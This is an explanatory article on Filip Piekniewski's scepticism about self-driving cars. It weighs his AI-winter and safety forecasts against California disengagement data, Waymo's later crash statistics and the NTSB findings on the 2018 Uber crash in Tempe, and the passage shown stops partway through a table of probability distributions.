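# Filip Piekniewski's critique of self-driving cars and Tesla Autopilot claims

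## Who Piekniewski is and what he claims about self-driving cars

Filip Piekniewski is a Polish computer scientist in San Diego who works on machine vision. Since 2016 he has argued on his personal blog that self-driving cars are much further off than the companies developing them claim, and that their artificial intelligence lacks something basic. He writes as a practitioner, often sarcastically, and has covered the subject so often that his posts now form a chronological record of his predictions.

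Piekniewski began criticizing claims about self-driving cars when companies were setting confident deadlines for them. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in 2015 that a fully autonomous car would be on the road in 2018. General Motors was aiming for 2019 and Ford for 2021, according to Popular Science's 2018 article *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, which cited Piekniewski among the doubters.

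### From simulated neurons to automated shops

Piekniewski defended his doctorate at Warsaw University in 2009 and taught mathematical neuroscience in his home town, Toruń. His early papers are about spiking neural networks, which are computer models of nerve cells that communicate in pulses. He then worked at Brain Corporation, a robotics company in San Diego. By 2017, when he prepared the slides *Predictive Vision Model* for a university talk, he had moved to Koh Young Research America, which works on the visual inspection of electronics.

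The talk took its title from the project he cares about most, the Predictive Vision Model (PVM), a neural network that learns by predicting its own sensory input. *Unsupervised Learning from Continuous Video in a Scalable Predictive Recurrent Network* (Piekniewski, Laurent and colleagues, 2016) describes the PVM as a hierarchy of many small units. Each unit predicts how its signal will change, compresses what it receives, and uses context from elsewhere in the network to improve the prediction. Each unit learns locally, and the network trains on unlabeled video.

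Their reason for building it this way applies directly to driving. They filmed a green basketball rolling across a naturally lit room. In individual frames, its colour ranged from blue-green to yellow-green, and shadows and reflections changed its apparent shape. A network that sorts still images into categories has to treat these frames as unrelated pictures, while one trained on video of the rolling ball might learn that light and motion change how things look. The team tested PVM on following objects with a moving camera, reasoning that a one-year-old can do it, and reported results on par with or better than the best trackers of the day. Self-driving cars were among the uses they had in mind. Piekniewski had a stake in the argument from the start, since he was offering an alternative to the method he criticised.

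Piekniewski started the blog in April 2016 to explain how PVM relates to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples (Piekniewski, 2016). He soon turned from research notes to criticizing other people's claims. In *AI - the no bullshit approach* (2020), he called his ranting on the blog "mostly a side project to vent" and said he spent most of his time building things.

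By then he was building automated shops at Accel Robotics. The company's Valet Market, according to the trade publication Retail Customer Experience, lets customers walk in, pick up goods and leave while cameras work out the bill. Piekniewski (2019), in *AI update, late 2019*, called this kind of work "quite doable" with existing technology, unlike the industry's moonshots. Two years later Piekniewski (2021), in *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality*, predicted that AI would probably do away with cashiers but would not replace drivers any time soon. For him, the difference lies in the consequences of a mistake, because a shop carries none of the liability of a car. He was advertising his employer when he wrote this, but the comparison also shows that he thinks AI works where mistakes do little harm.

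### What counts as self-driving

The industry grades automation on a scale from 0 to 5 set by SAE, the Society of Automotive Engineers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that the wording of the levels varies slightly between sources, but the outline is the same.

| Level | What the car does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Controls either steering or speed | Drives, and handles everything else |
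| 2 | Controls steering and speed together | Supervises at all times |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives itself within set limits, such as a mapped area | Nothing, inside those limits |
| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | Nothing |

The important distinction is between driver assistance and a driverless car. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which means the human is responsible for the entire journey, however well the car steers. A Level 4 car does not need a human at the controls.

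Piekniewski's own usage is looser. In a note to *What would an autonomous car do?* (2017), he explained that by "autonomous" he meant Level 5, with the passenger entirely dependent on the software. He said Level 4 allows a person to take over in unusual conditions, and doubted that the person would be paying enough attention to do so. That worry is serious for Levels 2 and 3 but does not apply to a Level 4 taxi with an empty front seat, which has to cope or come to a safe stop by itself. The distinction affects how one judges his predictions, because Level 5 could stay decades away while Level 4 taxis spread from city to city.

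### The thesis

Piekniewski made his most careful statement of the case in May 2017, in *Autonomous car safety myths and facts*. He wrote that he would like to use a driverless car and did not think one fundamentally impossible, but that the technology was "not mature enough", both in the basic building blocks of AI and in economic feasibility. So a driverless car that works somewhere would refute him only if it also handled ordinary variety on the road and fares could cover its cost.

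Piekniewski traces the thesis to 2016, and two posts from that autumn contain most of it. The first, *Self driving mirage* (2016), answers six popular claims about self-driving cars. "I'm not against the technology, I'm against the hype," he wrote. He accepted that good sensors would stop a car from hitting fixed obstacles. But he argued that the car could not read the intentions of other people on the road, and that nobody could explain to it in words what to do when something odd happened. He also doubted that being safer than the average human was much of an achievement, because a small group of very bad drivers can pull the average down a long way.

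Piekniewski also disputed the economic case for self-driving cars. He argued that sharing driverless cars would not stop them from standing idle, as enthusiasts claimed, because demand for travel comes in peaks. A fleet big enough for rush hour would be idle for much of the rest of the day, just as private cars are. He expected families with child seats to keep wanting their own car, and he suspected that public transport would solve more of the problem for less money.

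A month later, Piekniewski's *More thoughts on the self driving car* (2016) discussed the AI. Tesla had just released a video of a car driving itself. He found it impressive but pointed out that the light was soft and even, the lane markings were all visible and nothing unusual happened. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had shown a car steered by a small neural network in the 1980s, and he considered the newer technique essentially the same, but on faster computers. A human driver can tell a plastic bag in the air from a brick falling off a truck because people have a feel for how objects move. Cars had no such understanding. He did not believe more deep learning would supply it, but he thought PVM might after a few more years of research.

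The drawings in *What would an autonomous car do?*, which followed in January 2017, include an open manhole and a desert road that pranksters have lined with stop signs. He told Vice that these were only examples of possible "unknown unknowns", and that fixing them one at a time would therefore achieve little.

In late 2019, Piekniewski expected nothing "really usable by 2025", even with a scientific breakthrough. Without one, he thought self-driving cars would probably remain out of reach for decades. He made an exception for slow, heavily geofenced services (confined to a mapped area) in places like university campuses. That exception has turned out to be too narrow, since Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now carries paying passengers through ordinary city traffic.

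### Driving as the test of deep learning

Piekniewski used self-driving cars as evidence about AI in general, which made him briefly famous in May 2018. *AI winter is well on its way* (Piekniewski, 2018) forecast an AI winter, a period in which interest and funding collapse after promises go unmet. Popular Science describes two earlier ones. The first followed a 1966 report to the US government that found machine translation slower, more expensive and less accurate than human translators. The second began in the late 1980s and lasted into the mid-1990s.

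His argument for a third began with diminishing returns. Researchers were using vastly more computing power than in 2012, when a network called AlexNet transformed image recognition, yet accuracy at classifying images had levelled off after roughly the first tenfold increase. The most spectacular recent successes were in games, where a computer can generate as much practice data as needed, which nobody can do with real streets. Driving required deep learning to work in the real world, so its weaknesses would show there first.

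He also gave a technical reason to expect failure. Some developers, notably the chipmaker Nvidia, had promoted end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns camera images directly into driving actions. Piekniewski thought this was right in one respect, because much of human driving is reflex that people never put into words. But an image contains tens of thousands of numbers or more, while the driving command the network learns from contains only a few, so the network can match the command by relying on accidental patterns in the image. He proposed, as with PVM, making the network predict the whole next image as well as the action, which would give it far more errors to learn from. As evidence that the existing approach was failing, he cited Nvidia's poor figures in California's road tests and the Uber test car that had killed a pedestrian in Arizona that March.

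In a follow-up that June, Piekniewski corrected the many readers who thought he had meant that enthusiasm for AI was already fading. He said the hype was doing very well on the surface but cracking underneath. Hype lags behind events, he wrote, much as people keep talking up a stock while they look for someone to buy their shares. He also argued that current profits would not prevent an AI winter if returns fell short of what investors expected. His forecast depends on his claim that autonomous vehicles were both the focal point of AI investment and the application least likely to materialise. He gave no figures to show that AI investment centred on them.

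By October the original post had drawn nearly a quarter of a million views. In *AI winter - update*, Piekniewski (2018) repeated that he had never said the hype was declining, and collected new signs of trouble. Cruise, the driverless-car subsidiary of General Motors, was missing its targets, and there were rumours that Uber might sell its self-driving unit. He did not say when the winter would come. In May he had compared the task to predicting a stock-market crash, which is almost certain to happen but impossible to time. This makes his forecast very hard to prove wrong. In May 2021, still convinced that the self-driving dream would end, and the AI boom with it, Piekniewski conceded that this was taking "longer than I anticipated", so he evidently had some schedule in mind.

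### The companies that gave up

Meanwhile, Piekniewski kept track of self-driving companies that failed. The Robot Report noted that Drive.ai, founded in 2015 to fit existing vehicles with deep-learning software, had run a pilot shuttle service in Frisco, Texas, and had once been valued at $200 million. Apple took it over in June 2019, mainly for its engineers. Piekniewski cited reports that Drive.ai was days from running out of cash, and explained why employees with stock options probably got nothing.

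In December 2020 Uber handed its self-driving division to the start-up Aurora and took a stake in Aurora (Chapman and Hull, 2020, *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*). Piekniewski's interpretation was that Uber had in effect paid Aurora to take the unit. Aurora announced that it would work on long-haul trucks before robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said that timid driving annoys a passenger but makes no difference to a roll of toilet paper, according to the German broadcaster DW. Piekniewski wrote that Lyft then passed its own unit to Toyota, and that Cruise bought the start-up Voyage. He had heard that Cruise paid less for Voyage than investors had put in, though he marked this as an unconfirmed rumour.

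These exits fit the economic half of his thesis well, since companies with money and talent concluded that the product was too far away to keep funding. The exits are weaker evidence about the technology, because a young industry with too many entrants can shrink this way even when the product is sound. Uber's engineers went to a competitor, as did Voyage's, and Chapman and Hull described the Aurora deal as creating a larger rival to the market leader.

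In October 2023, Piekniewski published a summary of what had become of the roughly $100 billion invested in driverless cars. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, relayed that six companies were out of business and three were struggling, which left Tesla, Waymo and Aurora, plus a few smaller firms not on the list. Marcus objected that Tesla hardly belonged among the survivors, because it was not testing anything without a human in the car. He called Piekniewski perhaps the only person who had been even more sceptical than he was.

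Marcus wrote his essay as Cruise was collapsing. California had just withdrawn the company's permission to operate without a safety driver, after one of its cars dragged a woman along a street and Cruise did not at first acknowledge the dragging. Cruise's cars were suspended nationwide before he finished the essay. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and merged what remained into its driver-assistance work.

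By then Piekniewski was almost ready to declare the effort to build self-driving cars over. Marcus agreed that a winter would probably follow across the industry if Alphabet gave up on Waymo, but he thought it would pass. Alphabet did not give up on Waymo. Marcus expected reliable driverless cars to arrive eventually and to become safer than people, who get tired and distracted, but he thought somebody would first have to invent an AI that can reason. Piekniewski had also said in 2017 that driverless cars were not impossible, and both men believe the cars need a different kind of AI. Marcus hopes for a combination of neural networks and older, rule-based methods, while Piekniewski would start from prediction.

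### How the AI-winter forecast fared

The retreat from driverless cars that Piekniewski predicted happened between about 2019 and 2024, but the general collapse that was supposed to follow did not. Investors turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and Marcus was already complaining in October 2023 that the euphoria over them starved other research of money. The boom was still going three years later.

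Piekniewski predicted that the failure of self-driving cars would bring down the AI boom, but the boom outlasted most of the companies on his list. Its length does not rule out a crash by his own test of June 2018, which compares returns with what investors expect, but something other than self-driving cars would have to cause one. In *Singularity missed*, he still sees a "fatal weakness" in AI that learns correlations, because it can be right very often and for the wrong reasons.

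## Disengagement reports compared with human crash rates

Piekniewski drew most of his numbers from California, which for years required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report how often the technology failed or a human had to step in. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports annually. Between 2017 and 2020 he wrote a post about each new set of reports, comparing the cars with human drivers, and each time he concluded that the cars were much less safe.

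### How the comparison works

California's regulations counted a disengagement when the car left autonomous mode because of a detected failure in the technology, or when the test driver had to take control immediately for the car to operate safely.

Piekniewski divided each company's autonomous miles by its disengagements. He plotted the results alongside human rates for crashes and deaths on a logarithmic scale, where each step is ten times the one before. The values range too widely for an ordinary scale, since the weakest test cars went fewer than 20 miles between disengagements, while American drivers cover roughly 100 million miles for each death.

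Piekniewski accepted that a disengagement is not a crash. Comparing disengagements with human crash rates therefore requires an estimate of the share that would have become crashes if nobody had intervened. In 2019 he admitted that this share was unknown and told readers to choose their own. His estimate varied from year to year, and the size of the gap between self-driving cars and human drivers depends heavily on it.

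### The posts of 2017 to 2020

Piekniewski's first post, on the 2016 data, listed 5,128 miles per disengagement for Waymo, 638 for BMW, 246 for Nissan, 196 for Ford and 17.6 for the parts supplier Delphi. Waymo's lead came partly from how it counted. After each takeover, the company simulated what the car would have done without the human, and it reported the event only if the outcome was dangerous. In nine of the 124 reported cases the car would have hit something, which is one collision every 70,652 miles. For the other companies, Piekniewski assumed one crash per hundred disengagements. He also assumed that one crash in ten would be fatal. He calculated one death every 17,600 to 706,520 miles, compared with one every 100 to 200 million miles for human drivers, and concluded that the cars were 100 to 10,000 times less safe.

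His last assumption, that one collision in ten would be fatal, counted against the cars, although he thought all of these assumptions favoured them. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compiled police records from the areas where Waymo operates and found that about one crash involvement in 184 was fatal. At that ratio, Waymo's simulated collisions imply one death every 13 million miles. That is about seven times worse than the national average he quoted, whereas his ratio makes it more than a hundred times worse.

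A year later, Piekniewski (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2018 update*, emphasized crashes. He saw disengagements as about a hundred times more frequent than human crashes. Even if only one disengagement in ten would have caused a crash, which he considered very optimistic, the cars were still ten times worse than human drivers. He also thought progress was levelling off. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017) had reported a fall from 0.80 to 0.20 disengagements per thousand miles in a year, or about one every 5,000 miles, but the next year's rate was only slightly better, at one every 5,595 miles. He thought the remaining disengagements came from unusual situations that call for common sense, which better sensors would not supply. He admitted that one or two data points made a weak trend, and the following year Waymo's distance between disengagements nearly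 doubled, to 11,017 miles.

Piekniewski (2019), in *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2019 update*, called that number impressive. He assumed that one disengagement in three would have led to a crash and one in thirty to a death, so Waymo would crash every 33,000 miles. His family had driven about 60,000 miles since 2014 without causing a crash. The previous year he had used one in ten, which works out to a crash every 56,000 miles on that year's figure, so anyone comparing the two posts would think Waymo had got worse in a year when its disengagement rate halved. He had offered one in ten as a generous allowance, not as his estimate. Still, the only measured share he had, Waymo's nine in 124, is about one in fourteen, which is closer to one in ten than to one in three.

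Waymo cites national figures for 2022 showing that 10.5 million vehicles were in police-reported crashes over 3.2 trillion miles, or one crashed vehicle every 304,000 miles. Waymo's cars drove 11,017 miles per disengagement in 2018, and how that compares with the human rate depends heavily on the share of disengagements assumed to have ended in a crash without human intervention.

| Share of disengagements that would have been crashes | Miles per would-be crash | Crash rate compared with human drivers |
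|---|---|---|
| All of them | 11,017 | 28 times as high |
| One in three (Piekniewski's choice in 2019) | 33,000 | 9 times as high |
| One in ten (his generous case in 2018) | 110,000 | 3 times as high |
| Nine in 124 (Waymo's simulations for 2016) | 152,000 | Twice as high |

Even the bottom row may be too harsh on self-driving cars, because people do not report every minor crash to the police. Robohub, a robotics website, estimates that human drivers have some sort of "ding" about every 100,000 miles. By that estimate, and with the simulated share, Waymo's cars were already doing slightly better than people in 2018. The DMV data could not show which comparison was right.

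In the last post in the series, *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2020 update*, Piekniewski (2020) wrote that the gap had narrowed to about one order of magnitude for Waymo and Cruise. If the trends held, he wrote, nobody should expect a safely deployable car in less than ten years. He was more pessimistic himself, expecting the curves to flatten close to where they were without a real breakthrough in AI, and he thought Waymo's already had.

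Academic researchers using the same reports could be just as critical. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018) counted 42 accidents in 1.1 million autonomous miles and judged the cars 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers. But California required a report for any damage, so many of the recorded accidents were trivial. Teoh and Kidd (2017) had used the accident descriptions to exclude such cases and found that Google's cars crashed 64% less often than human drivers. Piekniewski distrusted crash counts and preferred disengagements because those cars carried trained humans ready to intervene.

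### Why the reports were a poor measure

Piekniewski raised most of the objections himself. Companies did not count the same things. Apple at first reported every event, about one per mile, then changed its classification in mid-2018 and reported only 28 important events in the next 56,000 miles. The new definition alone made its cars look about 2,000 times better. Mileage was also easy to manipulate. Delphi had no disengagements in 2018, but it had driven fewer than 300 miles. When the Chinese company Baidu suddenly reported an extraordinary figure for 2019, he suspected that it had driven repeatedly around an easy stretch of freeway in sunny weather.

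Companies could also test in other states or report almost no driving, as Tesla did for 2019 with 12.2 miles. According to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, Waymo drove nearly two million miles nationwide in 2017, only 352,000 of them in California. Piekniewski argued that such gaps made the figures look too good, since companies could do their difficult testing elsewhere. Deliberately testing in difficult places would have the opposite effect, making a company score worse than one that stayed on easy roads. Waymo said it did this and welcomed the resulting disengagements because each one exposed a problem to fix.

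By 2020 he was calling the numbers "very close to meaningless". He took his ten-year forecast from them in the same post.

The state came to a similar view. Regulations adopted on April 28, 2026 ended disengagement reporting because, in the words of the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report miles driven, system failures, and immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a human has to drive or retrieve it. Test fleets must also report hard braking on faster roads. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) points out another weakness of the old system, which covered only cars running under a testing permit. A company that moved to commercial service no longer had to report disengagements for those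 cars.

### How many miles prove a car safe

Counting deaths directly would avoid all this guesswork, but deaths are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out the consequences in *Driving to Safety* (2016), which Piekniewski lists among the sources for his chart. They started from a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Call the rate per mile *r*. If a driverless fleet were exactly as deadly as people, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than people, one needs a deathless run so long that an equally deadly fleet would manage it only 5% of the time:

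(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *r*) ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A single death during testing raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo drove 1.2 million test miles in California in 2018, and at that pace 275 million miles would have taken about 230 years.

The website Driverless Future objected that this treats deaths as if they were unrelated to other crashes. A car that is much better than people at avoiding ordinary collisions is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones, so the more common crashes provide useful evidence long before the deaths do. The objection is sensible, but it assumes the car has no special weakness in rare and deadly situations. Piekniewski thought it did, and wrote in 2020 that all the risk was in the tail of the distribution, so inferring safety from statistics was misguided.

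### Crashes with nobody at the wheel

When Piekniewski wrote these posts, there were hardly any crash figures for cars without a human driver, but by the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
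|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways, where it has driven too little for a comparison, and counts only passenger vehicles. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars spend the most time, because busy city streets have more crashes. It also raises the benchmark's injury crash count to include the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

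In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues removed automated-car crashes that people would not bother to report, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars between 2021 and 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would not have called the police for 78% of them. This left Waymo's driverless cars with 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

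The study interprets the crashes independently but relies on Waymo for the mileage. Its results vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where the data covered very few miles.

Most of Piekniewski's earlier complaints about crash statistics can be checked against these results. He had said that test fleets looked safe because they were new, well-maintained cars with attentive professionals on board, driving familiar routes in good weather. The cars in these results had no professionals on board. On the age of the cars, Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million driverless miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models. Weather is only partly tested, since none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow.

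Piekniewski also wanted a comparison with sober drivers, but nobody has the mileage data to make one properly. He estimated that removing drunk drivers would cut the human death rate by at least half. If it also halved the human injury rate, Waymo's injury rate would still be 64% lower.

### The dispute over deaths and benchmarks

Some critics remain unpersuaded. The transport writer David Zipper argued in Bloomberg in January 2026 that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are safer than people. According to a rebuttal, The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, he relied partly on deaths and counted them inconsistently, using deaths per mile for people and involvement in fatal crashes for Waymo. Since many fatal crashes involve several vehicles, the second method makes any fleet look more dangerous. (The writer of the rebuttal disclosed that his or her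 wife works at Google.)

By then, two people had died in crashes involving a Waymo. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars, including a Waymo, waiting at a traffic light and killed someone in another car. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then struck and killed the rider. If each death is divided among the vehicles in the crash, Waymo's total is about half a death in 127 million miles, compared with one death per 80 million miles for human drivers.

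The Argument agrees that this proves little, and Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it has too few miles. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 271 million miles of driving would produce about six involvements in fatal crashes. In June 2026, the State Assembly's briefing counted two deaths nationwide for all companies since 2021. Even if both deaths are attributed to Waymo, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer by chance about one time in sixteen. The case for Waymo's safety therefore rests on injuries and airbag deployments, where the counts are large.

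The gap between Waymo's crash rate and the human rate depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues arrive at 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and concentrates on the busy districts it serves, whereas Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area and did not add unreported crashes. Waymo's own rate in the city is 0.67, about half of the lower benchmark, so it is below the human rate on either measure, but the size of the difference is less certain.

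Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which also complicates the comparison because there were fewer people to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the airbag results are about as good as the injury results. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their findings may not hold for other companies or for cities Waymo has not yet entered, and that being safer than the average human driver, who is sometimes drunk or distracted, does not by itself make a car safe.

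### What became of the forecast

Around the time of his 2020 post, Piekniewski went to Phoenix, hoping that Waymo would prove him wrong. He reported that the company had assigned four cars to a public ride event and that no rides were left after two hours. He took this as a sign that the technology did not really work even on a sunny day in the suburbs. Later that year, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix. It covered only 74,000 driverless miles in 2020, but Phoenix has since accounted for 92 million, more than any other city.

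In May 2021 Piekniewski still judged Waymo to be "in no position to scale" beyond a few geofenced suburbs, because its cars needed precise maps, good weather, clean sensors and a lot of maintenance. Waymo's cars have since driven 82 million miles in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles. By April 2026 Waymo was serving 11 American cities and making more than half a million trips a week, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026). It has since added San Diego, Tampa and Denver, where the winters will test his claim that the cars need good weather. It also plans to start in London and Munich.

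The verdict about suburbs was wrong, and the ten-year forecast failed well before the ten years were up, at least for cars confined to mapped areas. His prediction that the disengagement curves would flatten is harder to judge, but it mattered less than he supposed, because a driverless car can avoid crashes without handling every difficulty alone. It can stop or ask a remote human for advice, as Waymo's cars do. In a test car, the same difficulty might have counted as a disengagement.

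In 2018 Piekniewski wrote that nobody could seriously claim self-driving cars were safer than human drivers until their disengagement rate fell well below the human crash rate. When that happened, he wrote, "I will gladly acknowledge it." California no longer collects disengagement figures, so nobody can apply his test there as he worded it. The injury results show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the city streets where it operates. Waymo drove more than nine-tenths of the miles behind those results after October 2023, when Piekniewski summed up the industry's losses.

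## The Uber crash and the long tail of rare situations

The claim underlying Piekniewski's statistics is that a self-driving car does not understand what it sees, so sooner or later it will meet something it cannot handle. In May 2018 he thought the clearest proof yet was a crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car had struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road on the evening of March 18. He relied on the *Preliminary Report* (2018) of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, which was published four days before his post. The final report, published in November 2019, changes the account of the crash in several places.

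### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It was driving itself along a mapped test route at just under the 45 mph limit, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The street was lit, but the pedestrian was crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's data to reconstruct what the software did.

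| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for the pedestrian | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
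| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; car plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the wheel |

Every time the label changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and predicted her path from the new label. It usually expected a vehicle or bicycle to continue along its lane, and it assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Uber's list of possible pedestrian goals did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk. So although the sensors followed her for more than five seconds, the software predicted for most of that time that she would stay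 out of the way.

Uber's engineers also worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited one second in case the operator took over or the alarm proved false. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late to prevent this one, and the design did not allow hard braking just to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands.

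The operator told investigators that she was watching the car's display and not using either of her phones. Records later showed that her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it.

### Naming an object and avoiding it

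Piekniewski found it striking that the software spent seconds trying to work out what the object was, when the only sensible thing was to avoid hitting it. He argued that people avoid an object first and work out what it is afterwards. A driver may say, "I saw a cyclist, so I swerved," but in Piekniewski's account, fast circuits in the nervous system had treated the cyclist as an obstacle and turned the wheel before the driver formed that explanation. These reflexes rest on a feel for space, speed and the behavior of moving things that evolved long before cars. He accepted that they can misfire, as when a driver flinches at a wasp, but argued that researchers do not measure such skills or train machines to have them because people cannot easily put them into words.

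The final report supports him on the labels more strongly than the preliminary one could. A program that ignored the labels and extended the pedestrian's track across the road would have predicted that she was heading for the car's lane. Volvo's simpler braking system might have been enough. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors, and the car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

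But the software was predicting the pedestrian's path at each moment, even before it had settled on what she was, and its predictions were wrong. She entered the car's lane only about a second and a half before the impact, so avoiding her in good time meant forecasting where she would go, which depends partly on what kind of object is being tracked. A self-driving car needs to react to a person walking across a turning lane but not to a car waiting there. If it braked for everything beside its lane, it would be unusable.

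Piekniewski concluded that "a different paradigm is needed", yet Uber fixed this fault with fairly ordinary engineering. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for jaywalking and no longer suppressed braking. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because Uber already knew what had gone wrong, the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unexpected situations.

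The NTSB, however, named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, had no dedicated safety manager, and rarely checked the videos from the cameras facing its operators. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly pointed out in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) that immature technology is expected to fail in testing, so the company must make sure that the safety driver is engaged.

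All this makes the crash weaker evidence about the limits of AI than Piekniewski thought. It also wasn't a freak event. Uber had failed to design for jaywalkers, even though its operators routinely met them and its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

### Learning from pictures

If so much of driving is reflex, end-to-end learning is attractive because it skips the step of naming what the camera sees. Piekniewski nevertheless expected it to pick up accidental patterns. A small color image of 200 by 100 pixels contains 60,000 numbers, while the driver's response at that moment might be two, one for steering and one for speed. Many patterns in the image will happen to fit those two numbers. For example, if the drivers in the training footage usually slowed near a certain billboard because a junction came after it, the network can score well by slowing for billboards.

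He cited adversarial examples as evidence that networks learn such accidental patterns. These are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network's answer changes. In one from Koopman's slides, a network no longer recognizes a bus.

His remedy is to have the network predict the next image as well as the action, which in this example would give it 60,000 more numbers per frame to check its predictions against. But most of an image has no bearing on driving, so the network could use much of its capacity on leaves and clouds. And his team tested the Predictive Vision Model on the task of following objects, which is very different from driving a car.

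Piekniewski's suspicion of end-to-end learning has since gained some support, though his remedy remains largely untested. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman wrote that the method makes sophisticated behavior easier to get but can make a bad habit very hard to remove. He suspected that this was why a school district's attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses had failed, though he called it speculation.

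Piekniewski disagrees both with Musk and his supporters, who call lidar a crutch, and with the many others who consider it essential. In 2021 he granted that lidar cannot be strictly necessary, because people drive with eyes alone. But people also have a brain that builds a coherent model of their surroundings, whereas software that infers depth from camera images is noisy and fragile. Lidar provides the rough shape of the scene without that guesswork, and he thought Teslas would be "MUCH safer" with it. However, lidar does not show which objects might move or what the people nearby intend. The Tempe crash fits this position, because Uber's lidar had located the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact and the software still misjudged where she was going.

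### Averages that never settle

Even a car with good sensors has to deal with situations nobody prepared it for. In October 2018 Piekniewski quoted a press report in which a person familiar with Waymo said that "the edge cases are endless". In August 2022 he argued mathematically on Twitter that collecting more edge cases would not help, and he returned to the mathematics in *Fat tails are weird* (2024).

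The argument starts with averages. Piekniewski compares three probability distributions, which have these standard formulas:

| Distribution | Formula | Data needed to make the average ten times more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, with mean μ and spread σ | density = e^(−(x−μ)²/2σ²) ÷ (σ√(2π)) | 100 times as much |
| Pareto, with minimum m and α = 1.5 | chance of exceeding x = (m/x)^1.5 | 1,000 times as much |
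| Cauchy | density = 1 ÷ (π(1 + x²)) | No amount is enough |

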